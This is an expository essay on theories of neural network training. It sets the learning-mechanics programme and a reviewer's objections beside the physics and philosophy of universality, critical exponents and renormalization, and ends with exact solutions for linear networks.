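# What theories of neural network training can predict and explain, and what universality claims add

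## Predicting what trained networks share and explaining what one network does

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them from example data. Engineers choose the procedure but not the resulting weights, so a trained network can work well without anyone knowing how it works or why training produced that network rather than another. Theories of training dynamics describe how the weights, and quantities that depend on them, change during training. Some of these theories accurately predict what large families of trained networks have in common, such as the final value of a curvature measure. They have been much less useful for explaining a particular network, such as which of two equally good rules it learned from its data.

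*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) argues that such work is growing into a single science of training and proposes calling it learning mechanics. How much such a science could achieve depends on two easily confused distinctions, one between predicting a result and explaining it, and the other between what all networks of a kind share and what sets one of them apart.

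### How training works

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input, for example the pixel values of an image, and θ stands for all the weights together. Most networks compute f in layers. Each unit of a layer, a neuron, multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Layers between input and output are hidden layers. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and gradient descent lowers it in repeated small steps:

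θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way, and the learning rate η scales the step's length. Each step usually uses a random batch of the data, which makes the descent noisy. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of neurons per layer (the width).

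As the step size η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which satisfies dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists often start from gradient flow because they can analyse it with the tools of differential equations, though it leaves out every effect that depends on a finite step size.

A network's starting weights normally come from a random number generator. The generator's seed, a single number, determines those weights and the order in which the network sees the training data. A run is one training of one network, and it is determined by the architecture (the layout of the layers), data, hyperparameters and seed. Changing only the seed gives another run of the same class.

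A network with only two weights shows what the seed can decide. Let f(x) = abx, let the task be to return x unchanged, and scale the inputs so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow then gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

The sum of the two equations is d(a + b)/dt = (a + b)(1 − ab), so a + b never changes sign. A similar calculation shows that a² − b² stays constant. Unless a + b is exactly zero at the start, every run ends with ab = 1, and so with a network that computes the same function, but the final weights depend on the initial ones. Training leads from a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 to about (1.06, 0.94), and from a = −0.5 and b = 0.1 to about (−1.06, −0.94).

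Larger networks have far more freedom of this sort. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

### When two runs have the same solution

The solution is what a training run ends with. Whether two runs reach the same solution depends on the level of description, which is how finely we compare them. At the finest level, we compare their weights. We can also compare their representations, the patterns of internal activations that encode an input, or their algorithms, the steps from input to answer. We can ignore the networks' internals and compare only their input-output functions, or compare only their performance, measured by an overall score such as the loss.

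Suppose that networks with three hidden ReLU neurons receive two non-negative numbers, x and y, and should return the larger. By accident, y is the larger number in every training example. Here are four networks, built by hand, that would all fit such data perfectly:

- A computes relu(x) + relu(y − x). It starts from x and adds the amount by which y exceeds it.
- A′ is A with its neurons in another order.
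- B computes ½relu(x + y) + ½relu(x − y) + ½relu(y − x), which is half the sum plus half the gap.
- C computes relu(y). It returns the second number and ignores the first.

| Pair | Weights | Representations | Algorithm | Function | Performance on such data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | differ | same, up to order | same | same | same |
| A and B | differ | differ | differ | same | same |
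| A and C | differ | differ | differ | differ | same |

No test drawn from the same source as the training data would distinguish C from the other three networks, but the input (5, 2) would, because C returns 2 and the others return 5. A theory of the loss doesn't distinguish the four networks, so anyone who expects inputs like (5, 2) needs a theory of the function each network computes.

A shared feature is a property that all or nearly all runs in a stated class have. A specific outcome is a property that differs between runs in the same class. In the two-weight network, ab = 1 is a shared feature and the sign of the weights is a specific outcome. Each label applies to a property at a particular level of description, so a single run has many of both.

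### Prediction and explanation

A theory may predict a property without explaining it, or explain a property it could not have predicted. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same form. On their account, both deduce an event from general laws and the conditions that preceded it, but a prediction is made before anyone has observed the event. Critics found counterexamples in both directions. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not explain it. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that evolutionary theory can explain why a species has the traits it has even though nobody could have forecast them. Many later accounts hold instead that explaining an outcome means identifying what it depended on and how it would have differed had those things been different.

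The statistician Galit Shmueli applied the point to data analysis in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). A model for testing a causal account should represent the true relation as faithfully as possible. A model for forecasting new cases need not, because part of its error comes from estimating its parameters from limited data. A simpler, false model may have less of this error than the true one, so it can forecast better even though it is a worse explanation.

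Crossed with the difference between shared features and specific outcomes, this gives four kinds of result, and deep learning has examples of each.

| | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Loss falls as a power law with network size | Curvature settles near 2/η |
| Specific outcome | The function that one nearly linear run will end with | The algorithm inside one reverse-engineered network |

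Scaling laws are the clearest case of predicting a feature that trained networks share. Within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in network size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, so engineers can fit a curve to small models and predict the loss of a larger one. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the law is a power law or what sets its exponent.

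When every training step uses all the data, the sharpness (the loss surface's curvature in its most steeply curved direction) typically climbs and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The instability of gradient descent at high curvature explains this plateau. On a simple bowl-shaped loss ½λw², each step turns w into (1 − ηλ)w, so w oscillates and grows without limit if the curvature λ exceeds 2/η. On a real network's loss surface, the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. This explanation can also be used to predict what would happen under other conditions. For example, halving the learning rate should double the sharpness at the plateau.

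When training barely changes a network's internal features, theory can predict the outcome of a specific run. Such a network behaves throughout training almost like its linear approximation around the starting weights, so a theorist who has those weights and the training data can compute the function the run will end with, including the effects of its random seed, without training the network. This method fails for networks whose features change substantially. A cruder method works for any network, which is to train it twice with the same seed on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, but the second run explains nothing about the first.

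Explanations of single networks come mainly from mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face) and found that it encoded numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them with trigonometric identities. This explains how the finished network gets its answers, but even a complete diagram of its circuit would not explain why training settled on those frequencies when another seed leads to others.

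Much deep learning theory derives results that were already known. Such a derivation is called a retrodiction. It is usually weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the theorist could adjust the assumptions until they gave the known result and would probably not have published a version that didn't. But how freely the theorist could adjust the theory matters more than whether the result was already known. In 1915, general relativity accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Physicists took this as strong evidence because Einstein had no adjustable number with which to fit the drift.

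Theory has been less successful with scaling laws. Some theorists attribute the power law to the dimension of the data, others to the way networks represent more features than they have neurons, and others to power laws in the structure of the task. All of these explanations can produce a power law, so observing one doesn't show which is right. Simon and colleagues consider calculating the exponents in advance the decisive test, and they say no framework yet passes it robustly in realistic settings.

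### The learning mechanics programme

Older theories of machine learning asked which functions a model can represent and when a rule learned from limited data will hold for new data. For simple models they gave clean guarantees. Large neural networks do better than those guarantees can account for, and Simon and colleagues want a theory of another kind, one that forecasts the average case accurately and answers to experiment. They see no secret to uncover first. Anyone who trains a network knows its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty lies in how these ingredients interact across a vast number of dimensions. Five lines of work persuade them that it will yield:

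1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without its nonlinear operations, for example, learns the strongest patterns in its data first, one after another, and ordinary networks show a similar preference for simple patterns.
2. Networks become easier to describe in the limit of infinite width or depth, and the results often carry over to large finite ones.
3. A few bulk quantities obey simple empirical laws. Scaling laws and the sharpness plateau belong here.
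4. Theorists have separated the effects of some hyperparameters from the rest of training. The best-known result lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one.
5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

These lines support the claim in different ways. Solved models and infinite limits yield derivations. Empirical laws and common behaviour mostly still lack them, and count as evidence only if a simple regularity points to a simple cause. Physics has encouraging precedents where this worked out, since Kepler's laws came before Newton's mechanics and the gas laws before the molecular theory of gases. It did not work out for the Titius–Bode rule, a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, which fitted Uranus, failed for Neptune and never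 gained an accepted explanation. The paper itself warns that most bulk statistics of networks do not appear to follow any simple, general law.

The preference for bulk quantities comes from statistical physics. In an interview that Imbue, the AI company where Simon is a research fellow, published alongside the paper, Simon compared a box of 100 gas particles with a lungful of air, which has more than 10²⁰. The small box is harder to analyse because its behaviour depends on what each particle is doing, whereas the pressure and temperature of the air obey a simple law. A network of width ten resembles the small box because so much depends on its starting weights. At width 10,000, which is typical of large language models, some of that detail averages out. This helps a theory predict the loss, but makes it harder to predict specific outcomes that depend on the lost detail.

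The programme also depends on networks resembling one another. If they did not, Kunin said in the same interview, "every different model would require its own theory". The hope that they do has a precedent in universality in physics, where systems with different microscopic details can behave alike on large scales. Learning mechanics is therefore designed to be mainly a theory of what networks have in common.

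Simon and colleagues, who advocate the theory, list humility about its limits among the seven things they want from it. They do not want it to describe everything, and they expect it to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". This gap is awkward because researchers have reverse-engineered algorithms most completely in small networks trained on handcrafted tasks, so a theory of specific outcomes would be easiest to check there.

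The paper leaves questions that learning mechanics cannot answer to other fields. It compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. These levels have to be separate because meaning is hard to capture in formulas. Nobody can write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. Similarly, a quantitative theory of training will not on its own reveal what some part of a network represents.

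A theory of training could help interpretability researchers in two ways. It could test assumptions they now largely take on trust, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. It could also explain how circuits form during training, a role that Simon and colleagues compare to that of evolution in biology. Scriven's argument that evolutionary theory explains organisms without predicting them suggests that a theory of training might do the same for circuits.

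### Objections from a reviewer

Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong as LawrenceC, reviewed the paper in the month it came out. In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), Chan recommended it as an overview but found it more convincing that some theory will eventually exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. In Chan's view, the field has so far mostly served "to retrodict known empirical phenomena". Chan named one notable exception, the rules for transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones, but argued that engineers could have found these rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Chan added that the engineers he had talked to did not find academic theory useful for large language models.

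Simon and colleagues anticipated such doubts in their paper. They concede that a first-principles account of large language models is a long way off, but argue that "local theories" of small pieces of the system already help. They cite scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and theoretically motivated optimizers.

The examples on the list are not equally strong. Scaling laws are useful, but they are fitted curves, so they show the value of forecasting without a theory. Hyperparameter transfer is the better example because the theory supplies a rule that engineers can apply before they train the large model. A toy model is enough to derive the rule, but that is hardly an objection to a programme that puts toy models first among its methods. It is harder to tell how much the rule matters in practice. Simon said in the Imbue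 interview that it was heavily used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with what engineers told Chan, and both reports rest on personal knowledge.

The charge of retrodiction also fits some results better than others. Researchers documented the sharpness plateau in 2021 and had a general quantitative account of it in 2022, so that account was a retrodiction. Later equations that build on it describe the whole path of the weights through training, and Simon and colleagues report that they closely match experiments on realistic networks, at least when each step uses all the data. Chan also softened the verdict within days. After rereading the work on infinitely wide networks, Chan credited it with cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that had held up in practice, but still thought that a theory of which features networks learn was far from established.

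Chan's more serious objection is about scope. The review says learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so no rigorous way to audit one. Simon and colleagues answer that the two levels of study are complementary, with mechanistic interpretability finding the algorithm and learning mechanics able to give that work a firmer basis. This answer accepts Chan's description but disputes that it is a fault. Whether the division of labour works then depends on mechanistic interpretability, which Simon and colleagues describe as still largely qualitative.

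Some of Kunin's own research bears on both prediction and explanation. Kunin and Simon developed a framework that explains why networks trained on modular arithmetic come to use waves as features, and Kunin hopes to extend such results to other tasks whose structure researchers already know. Asked in the Imbue interview whether one could then predict the features a network acquires, Kunin said roughly yes, but perhaps not in advance. The result might instead be "an alternative algorithm" that reaches the same solution from the same data by steps a person can follow. Such an algorithm would explain the solution in the sense of showing what it depends on. To explain a specific outcome, it would also have to take the seed into account.

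Readers of the review disagreed about what the theory's limited success with frontier models means. One commenter took it as a sign that the complexity is in the data and that theorists should study the data. Chan replied that data alone cannot determine how a system generalizes, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it, and asked why one should expect an adequate explanation to exist at all. The same commenter made a comparison with statistical physics that bears on Chan's question. Behaving like a gas is a highly generic property of matter, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. The commenter expected the properties of neural networks to lie on a spectrum from generic to specific, with the loss presumably near the generic end. Experiments would have to show where the choice between the rules of A and C falls on that spectrum.

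## What universality means in physics and what it explains

In physics, universality often means that systems with different microscopic details share some of the same numerical properties. The standard example is matter near a critical point, and physicists worked out in the 1970s why universality occurs there. Their explanation also shows how much about each system universality does not determine.

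### Critical points

Seal the right amount of water in a strong vessel, so that part of it is liquid and part vapour, and heat it. The liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser until, at water's critical temperature of 647 K (374 °C), the difference between them disappears. Just below the critical temperature Tc, the gap between the two densities follows a power law:

ρ(liquid) − ρ(vapour) ∝ t^β, where t = (Tc − T)/Tc.

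The number β is a critical exponent. For water it is about 0.33, so coming eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the gap.

Critical temperatures differ greatly between substances. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, gives 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon, yet β is the same for both. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids near their critical points. He divided each density and temperature by the fluid's critical value, and the data for all eight fell on one curve.

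Some magnets and alloys have the same exponent as fluids. A uniaxial magnet, which can magnetize only along one line, loses its magnetization as it warms to its critical temperature. In some alloys of two metals, the atoms alternate regularly when cold and mix at random when hot. The magnetization and the regularity of the alloy both vanish as t^β, with β ≈ 0.33. Both quantities are order parameters, meaning that they are zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other.

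Other systems have other exponents. If a system's parts interact only over short distances, its exponent depends on the number of spatial dimensions, d, and the number of components of its order parameter, n. A density gap is a single number, so n = 1. For a magnet that can magnetize in any direction in space, n = 3.

| System | d | n | Calculated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniaxial magnetic film | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |
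| Fluid, uniaxial magnet, two-metal alloy | 3 | 1 | 0.326 |
| Superfluid helium | 3 | 2 | 0.349 |
| Magnet with no preferred axis | 3 | 3 | 0.369 |

Exponents that agree within experimental error can still differ. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses data from 1971 to group superfluid helium with ordinary fluids, because their measured exponents of 0.359 and 0.35 agree within experimental error. Rodriguez puts helium in a different class, which fits the more accurate calculations in the table.

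An older approximation, mean-field theory, replaces the varying influence of an atom's neighbours with an average. It gives β = ½ for every system in the table and so predicts more universality than there is. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) therefore argue, in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, that physicists needed to explain why the exponent depends only on the dimension and a few other features, rather than how different materials could share an exponent at all.

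### The central limit theorem as the simplest case

The explanation relies on coarse-graining, which means repeatedly averaging out small-scale detail and tracking what remains. The simplest case is the central limit theorem from probability theory. As more independent random numbers are added together, the distribution of their sum approaches the bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever distribution the individual numbers come from, within broad limits.

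Take a large collection of independent random numbers, all from one distribution with mean zero. Group them into pairs and replace each pair with

X′ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2.

This step halves the number of variables and discards the difference between the two members of each pair. Dividing by √2 keeps the spread the same, so the new distribution can be compared with the old one. Ten steps combine 1,024 original variables into one.

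A distribution's cumulants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, are numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, a measure of spread. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is (its skewness, once the variance is fixed), and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. Cumulants obey two convenient rules. Those of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its nth cumulant by cⁿ. The sum X₁ + X₂ therefore has an nth cumulant of 2κₙ, and dividing by √2 multiplies this by 2^(−n/2):

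κₙ′ = 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ.

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Third (skewness) | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1/1024 |

All higher cumulants shrink even faster. Suppose one collection consists of coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, and another of random waiting times with their mean subtracted. When the variance is scaled to 1, typical waiting times, such as those between radioactive decays, have a third cumulant of 2 and a fourth of 6, while the coin tosses have 0 and −2. After ten steps, the third and fourth cumulants are about 0.06 and 0.006 for the waiting times and 0 and −0.002 for the coin tosses, so two collections that started out very different are now hard to tell apart.

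A fixed point is something that the coarse-graining step leaves unchanged. The normal distribution with mean zero is a fixed point because all its cumulants beyond the variance are zero. Quantities that shrink under coarse-graining, such as the third and fourth cumulants, are called irrelevant, and those that grow are called relevant. The mean is relevant, so the example had to begin with a mean of exactly zero. A mean of 0.01 would have grown to 0.32 after ten steps. The variance does not change, so it is called marginal, and each value of the variance has its own fixed point.

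The same calculation shows some of the theorem's limits. If the two numbers in each pair were always equal, X′ would be √2 times X and the shape would never change, so the numbers must be close enough to independent. They also need a finite variance. In the Cauchy distribution, extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite, and the average of two Cauchy numbers has the same distribution as one of them. The Cauchy distribution is therefore a fixed point of a different step, one that divides the sum by 2 instead of √2. Sums of certain other heavy-tailed numbers approach it instead of the normal distribution.

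Even where the theorem applies, it gives the distribution of the sum, not the value of any one sum. The whole class shares the bell curve, but whether a particular set of 1,024 coin tosses comes out above or below zero depends on the details that the procedure averages away.

### Coarse-graining a magnet

Magnets are harder to analyse because neighbouring atoms influence each other. The Ising model, which dates from the 1920s, represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each pointing up (s = +1) or down (s = −1), with energy

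E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ.

The first sum runs over neighbouring pairs, so with a positive J the energy is lower when neighbours agree. The second represents an external magnetic field of strength h. As Rodriguez recounts, the model failed at its original purpose because it contradicts the later quantum-mechanical account of magnetism. Physicists still use it because it gives the right critical exponents for real fluids and magnets.

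In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed a way to coarse-grain such a grid. In a two-dimensional version, we divide the grid into blocks of three by three spins and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of them did. We then shrink the picture threefold, so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were, and look for the interactions that would make the new spins reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the originals. The result is another model of the same general kind, with different interaction strengths, and we can repeat the procedure on it. The renormalization group is the general theory of such procedures. Kenneth Wilson developed it into a practical method of calculation in the early 1970s.

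The correlation length is the distance over which the spins' fluctuations are related. Each coarse-graining step divides it by three, so the correlation length at a fixed point must be zero or infinite. It is zero when the spins are perfectly ordered or perfectly random, and infinite at the critical point, where patches of up spins contain patches of down spins, which contain smaller patches of up spins, and so on. This pattern looks much the same after coarse-graining.

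Only a few quantities matter near this critical fixed point. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each threefold step multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by 3 and the effect of a weak external field by about 7.8, so both quantities are relevant. Adding interactions between diagonal neighbours changes the critical temperature. Once we measure temperatures from the new critical value, the remaining effect of these interactions is irrelevant and shrinks to about a ninth of its size at each step. The exponent β is therefore the same with and without the diagonal interactions.

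The exponent follows from two of the fixed point's properties. Suppose that a step that shrinks lengths by a factor b multiplies the distance from the critical temperature, t, by b^y. Majority voting exaggerates any imbalance between up and down spins, so the step also multiplies the magnetization M by some factor b^x. Then

M(b^y t) = b^x M(t).

Choosing b so that b^y t = 1 gives M(t) = t^(x/y) M(1), so β = x/y. In two dimensions, x = 1/8 and y = 1, so β = 0.125. In three dimensions, x ≈ 0.518 and y ≈ 1.587, so β ≈ 0.326. Systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class, and they all have the same β because the fixed point determines x and y.

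A real magnet or fluid is finite, so its correlation length is never infinite and it never quite reaches the critical fixed point. According to Saatsi and Reutlinger, when a system is close to its critical temperature, its description comes near the fixed point under repeated coarse-graining and then moves away. It comes near enough for the fixed point's properties to determine the exponents.

### What universality leaves open

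A universality class does not determine the critical temperature. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the critical temperature is about 2.27 on a square grid and 3.64 on a triangular one, in units of J divided by Boltzmann's constant, while the exponent β is 1/8 on both. The constant in front of the power law and the range of temperatures over which the law holds also vary from one material to another. Water and xenon have little in common far from their critical points.

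Systems that share one set of exponents, including β, can differ in the exponents that describe how quickly they return to equilibrium after a disturbance. Physicists sort these systems into smaller classes when they study such rates.

Universality also leaves open the direction in which a magnet magnetizes. Without an external field, the energy of the Ising model stays the same if every spin flips. The laws therefore treat up and down alike, but a magnet that cools below its critical temperature has to settle into one or the other. This is symmetry breaking. Mean-field theory gives a simple picture of it, in which the magnetization m settles at a minimum of

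F(m) = −½tm² + ¼m⁴.

Below the critical temperature, where t is positive, the minima lie at m = +√t and m = −√t. The formula determines the size of the magnetization, with the mean-field exponent of ½, but not its sign.

In a real sample, the sign depends on stray magnetic fields and on the random motion of atoms during cooling. A large sample often splits into regions that settle differently. Even a stray field far too weak to notice can matter, because it is a relevant quantity whose effect grows almost eightfold with each step in the two-dimensional example instead of averaging out. Someone who knew the stray field could often predict and explain the magnet's direction, but they would be relying on a fact about that one sample, and the exponents of its class would not help.

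The two-weight network from the previous section has the same structure. Its loss stays the same if both weights change sign, and its starting weights correspond to the stray field. Larger networks have to be checked case by case for a similar symmetry relating their different solutions.

### What kind of explanation this is

Philosophers disagree about why the renormalization group explains anything, partly because there are two things to explain, which Rodriguez separates. The first is why xenon has an exponent of about 0.33. We can answer that xenon belongs to a class whose members all have this exponent, but that takes the class for granted. The second is why such a class exists, which the renormalization group was the first to explain.

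Batterman illustrates the difference with rainbows. The sizes and shapes of the drops in one shower may explain the rainbow we see today. But even having such an explanation for every rainbow arguably would not explain why rainbows look alike when the drops differ. Batterman also quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who considered a computer powerful enough to solve the quantum equations for a whole material. Even if it returned the right dependence on d and n, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". Retraining a network with the same seed likewise does not explain why training gives the result it does.

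Batterman and Rice argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that a model can help explain a pattern without resembling the systems that show it. One of their examples is a lattice gas, in which imaginary particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid, unlike the particles of any real fluid. After averaging, the model reproduces how a fluid flows smoothly through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. On their account, the match is explained by demonstrating that the many details in which the model and the fluid differ do not affect the flow at large scales, rather than by the features they share.

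Marc Lange's *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) raised three objections, and McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021) answered each of them. One objection is that explanation should run in only one direction. If the lattice gas explains the flow of water because the two belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the lattice gas equally well, yet no scientist explains a toy model by appealing to a real fluid. McKenna replies that the pattern across many fluids is what needs explaining, that the coarse-graining argument explains it, and that the lattice gas was never supposed to explain the water. This answers the objection but narrows the claim, because the argument explains why fluids flow alike and only indirectly why one particular fluid flows as it does.

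Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice do rely on common features, since all members of a class approach the same fixed point. McKenna accepts that this is a common feature but denies that citing it explains much without an account of how coarse-graining removes the other details. That seems right, but it means the two sides disagree less than they first appeared to.

The remaining objection concerns how much an explanation has to cover. Batterman and Rice want to know why the shared features are necessary for the pattern, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems have those features at all. Lange answers that an explanation can be complete even if it appeals to a symmetry it does not explain. McKenna holds that we must answer Batterman and Rice's questions before we can use the lattice gas to explain any real fluid, because otherwise its success might be a coincidence.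 That is a good reason to ask why the other details do not matter, but a weaker reason to ask why the systems have the shared features. Coarse-graining shows what follows if a magnet can magnetize along only one line, but the structure of the crystal explains why it is limited to that line.

Reutlinger had defended the simpler view that the renormalization group explains universality by identifying the features the systems share, namely dimension and symmetry. Batterman objects that this assumes only these features matter, when that is what needs explaining. Saatsi and Reutlinger develop an alternative view, that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. The renormalization group does this by showing how the exponents would change with a different dimension, a different symmetry or a longer range of interaction. On this view, fixed points are indispensable for finding these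 dependencies, but the exponents do not depend on the fixed points themselves, since nobody asks how a magnet would behave if its fixed point were different.

The central limit theorem suggests that both sides are describing parts of one result. The factor 2^(1 − n/2) shows that the third and fourth cumulants fade, which is what Batterman and Rice emphasize. It also shows that the mean and variance do not, so changing either would change the outcome, which is what Saatsi and Reutlinger emphasize. A calculation that shows which properties fade will usually also show which ones the outcome depends on.

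A further question is whether the explanation is causal. Many philosophers think it is not, and Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, examines three of their reasons:

- **The explanation leaves out causal details.** Sullivan points out that causal explanations often do. Golden moles and marsupial moles are not closely related but have similar fur and claws and no sight. Biologists explain this by their similar habitats, without giving the full history of either species.
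- **Coarse-graining is not an event in time.** Sullivan agrees but thinks this is beside the point, because no act of abstraction is a cause of what it describes. What matters is whether the coarse-grained model still represents the interactions in the material, and Sullivan argues that it does.
- **The explanation depends on an abstract space of possible models.** Weather forecasters also compare many models of the same weather, and each of these models can still represent causes.

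Sullivan contrasts critical exponents with an example that others have offered as clearly non-causal. Three children could not share 23 whole strawberries equally under any laws of nature, whereas critical exponents depend on how matter behaves. Sullivan claims that the usual arguments against a causal reading fail, but does not claim to have proved that the explanation is causal.

The central limit theorem is harder to fit into a causal account, since its derivation is the same whether the numbers come from coins or atoms. But using it to explain why measurement errors follow a bell curve also requires showing that many small, nearly independent disturbances produce those errors, which is a claim about causes. An explanation of universality may therefore need both a mathematical argument and evidence that the argument applies to the system being studied.

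### A checklist for universality claims

Since the 1970s, scientists have extended the word universality by analogy to other phenomena, including percolation (the spread of connections through a random network) and protein folding. Rodriguez describes these extensions as cases in which researchers found a similar lack of any characteristic scale and could apply the same mathematics. People also use the word more loosely for any behaviour that different systems share. A claim of universality in the physicist's sense should supply five things:

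1. **A stated class.** The claim should specify which systems it covers and which it excludes. "Three-dimensional systems with short-range interactions and a one-component order parameter" is a class. "Large neural networks" is not, until someone says which architectures, data and training procedures count.
2. **A stated quantity.** Systems can agree in one respect and differ in another, as magnets with the same β but different rates of relaxation do. For networks, the quantity might be the exponent of a scaling law or the similarity of two sets of representations, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.
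3. **A coarse-graining step.** There should be a definite operation that discards detail and yields a system of the same kind, so that it can be repeated. Common behaviour can arise without one. Pendulums and some electrical circuits obey the same equation of oscillation, and Rodriguez treats such cases as a different kind of universality that rests on a formal analogy.
4. **A reason why details drop out.** Ideally this is a calculation that gives a shrinking factor for each kind of detail, as in the table of cumulants. It should also identify the details that do not drop out.
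5. **A prediction for a new member.** It must be possible to tell that a system belongs to the class before measuring the quantity in question. Otherwise the class is only a list of systems that turned out to agree. In physics such predictions are precise enough to be awkward. An experiment on a space shuttle measured the exponent for the heat capacity of helium near its superfluid transition as −0.0127, whereas the best calculations give about −0.0153, and physicists have not resolved the discrepancy.

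A claim that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful. Guggenheim's 1945 curve covered a recognizable class and a definite quantity, and a chemist could have used it to predict the densities of a ninth fluid. But it had no coarse-graining step and did not explain why molecular details did not affect the curve. Many reports of common behaviour among neural networks have similar strengths and gaps, although some theorists have attempted renormalization calculations for these networks. A regularity without an explanation gives little indication of how far it extends. A chemist could not have inferred from Guggenheim's curve that uniaxial magnets would share its exponent and that superfluid helium would not.

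## Solvable models and infinitely large networks

Some theories of training try to solve the equations of gradient descent. Nobody can do this for a realistic network, so theorists remove the nonlinear operations, or let the network become infinitely wide or deep, and then check how much of the result holds in ordinary networks.

### A linear network with an exact solution

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations of a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear operations. The network computes f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the hidden layer changes how the network learns.

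The solution rests on four assumptions:

1. The steps are small enough for gradient flow to describe training.
2. The inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. All that the network can learn then lies in the correlations between inputs and desired outputs. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits these correlations into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength s. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish.
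3. The initial weights are aligned with the components, so that each component passes through the hidden layer along its own direction and does not interfere with the others.
4. The initial weights are small and balanced, with the same size on both sides of the hidden layer.

The first three assumptions reduce each component to a single weight a into the hidden layer and a single weight b out of it. These obey the equations of the two-weight network from the first section, with the target s in place of 1:

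τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

The constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network's current strength on the component is u = ab, and the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u).

With balanced weights, a² + b² = 2u, and so

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs short of food. Growth is slow while u is small, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. It speeds up as both weights grow and stops when u reaches s. Starting from u₀, the solution is

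u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

and the component is half learned at the time

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Suppose u₀ = 0.001. A component with s = 4 is half learned at about 1.04τ, and one with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. When the strong component is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them.

The formula predicts the order of learning from the data and the size of the initial weights. It also explains that order by showing what would change it. Without the hidden layer, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every component would be half learned at 0.69τ regardless of its strength. The strong component is learned first because the two layers amplify each other's learning, and a stronger correlation speeds this up.

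Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that started from small random weights, for which the third and fourth assumptions hold only roughly. The networks learned 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features arranged in a hierarchy. The predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and networks with a nonlinear operation, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that smaller initial weights, more layers and noisier batches all strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time.

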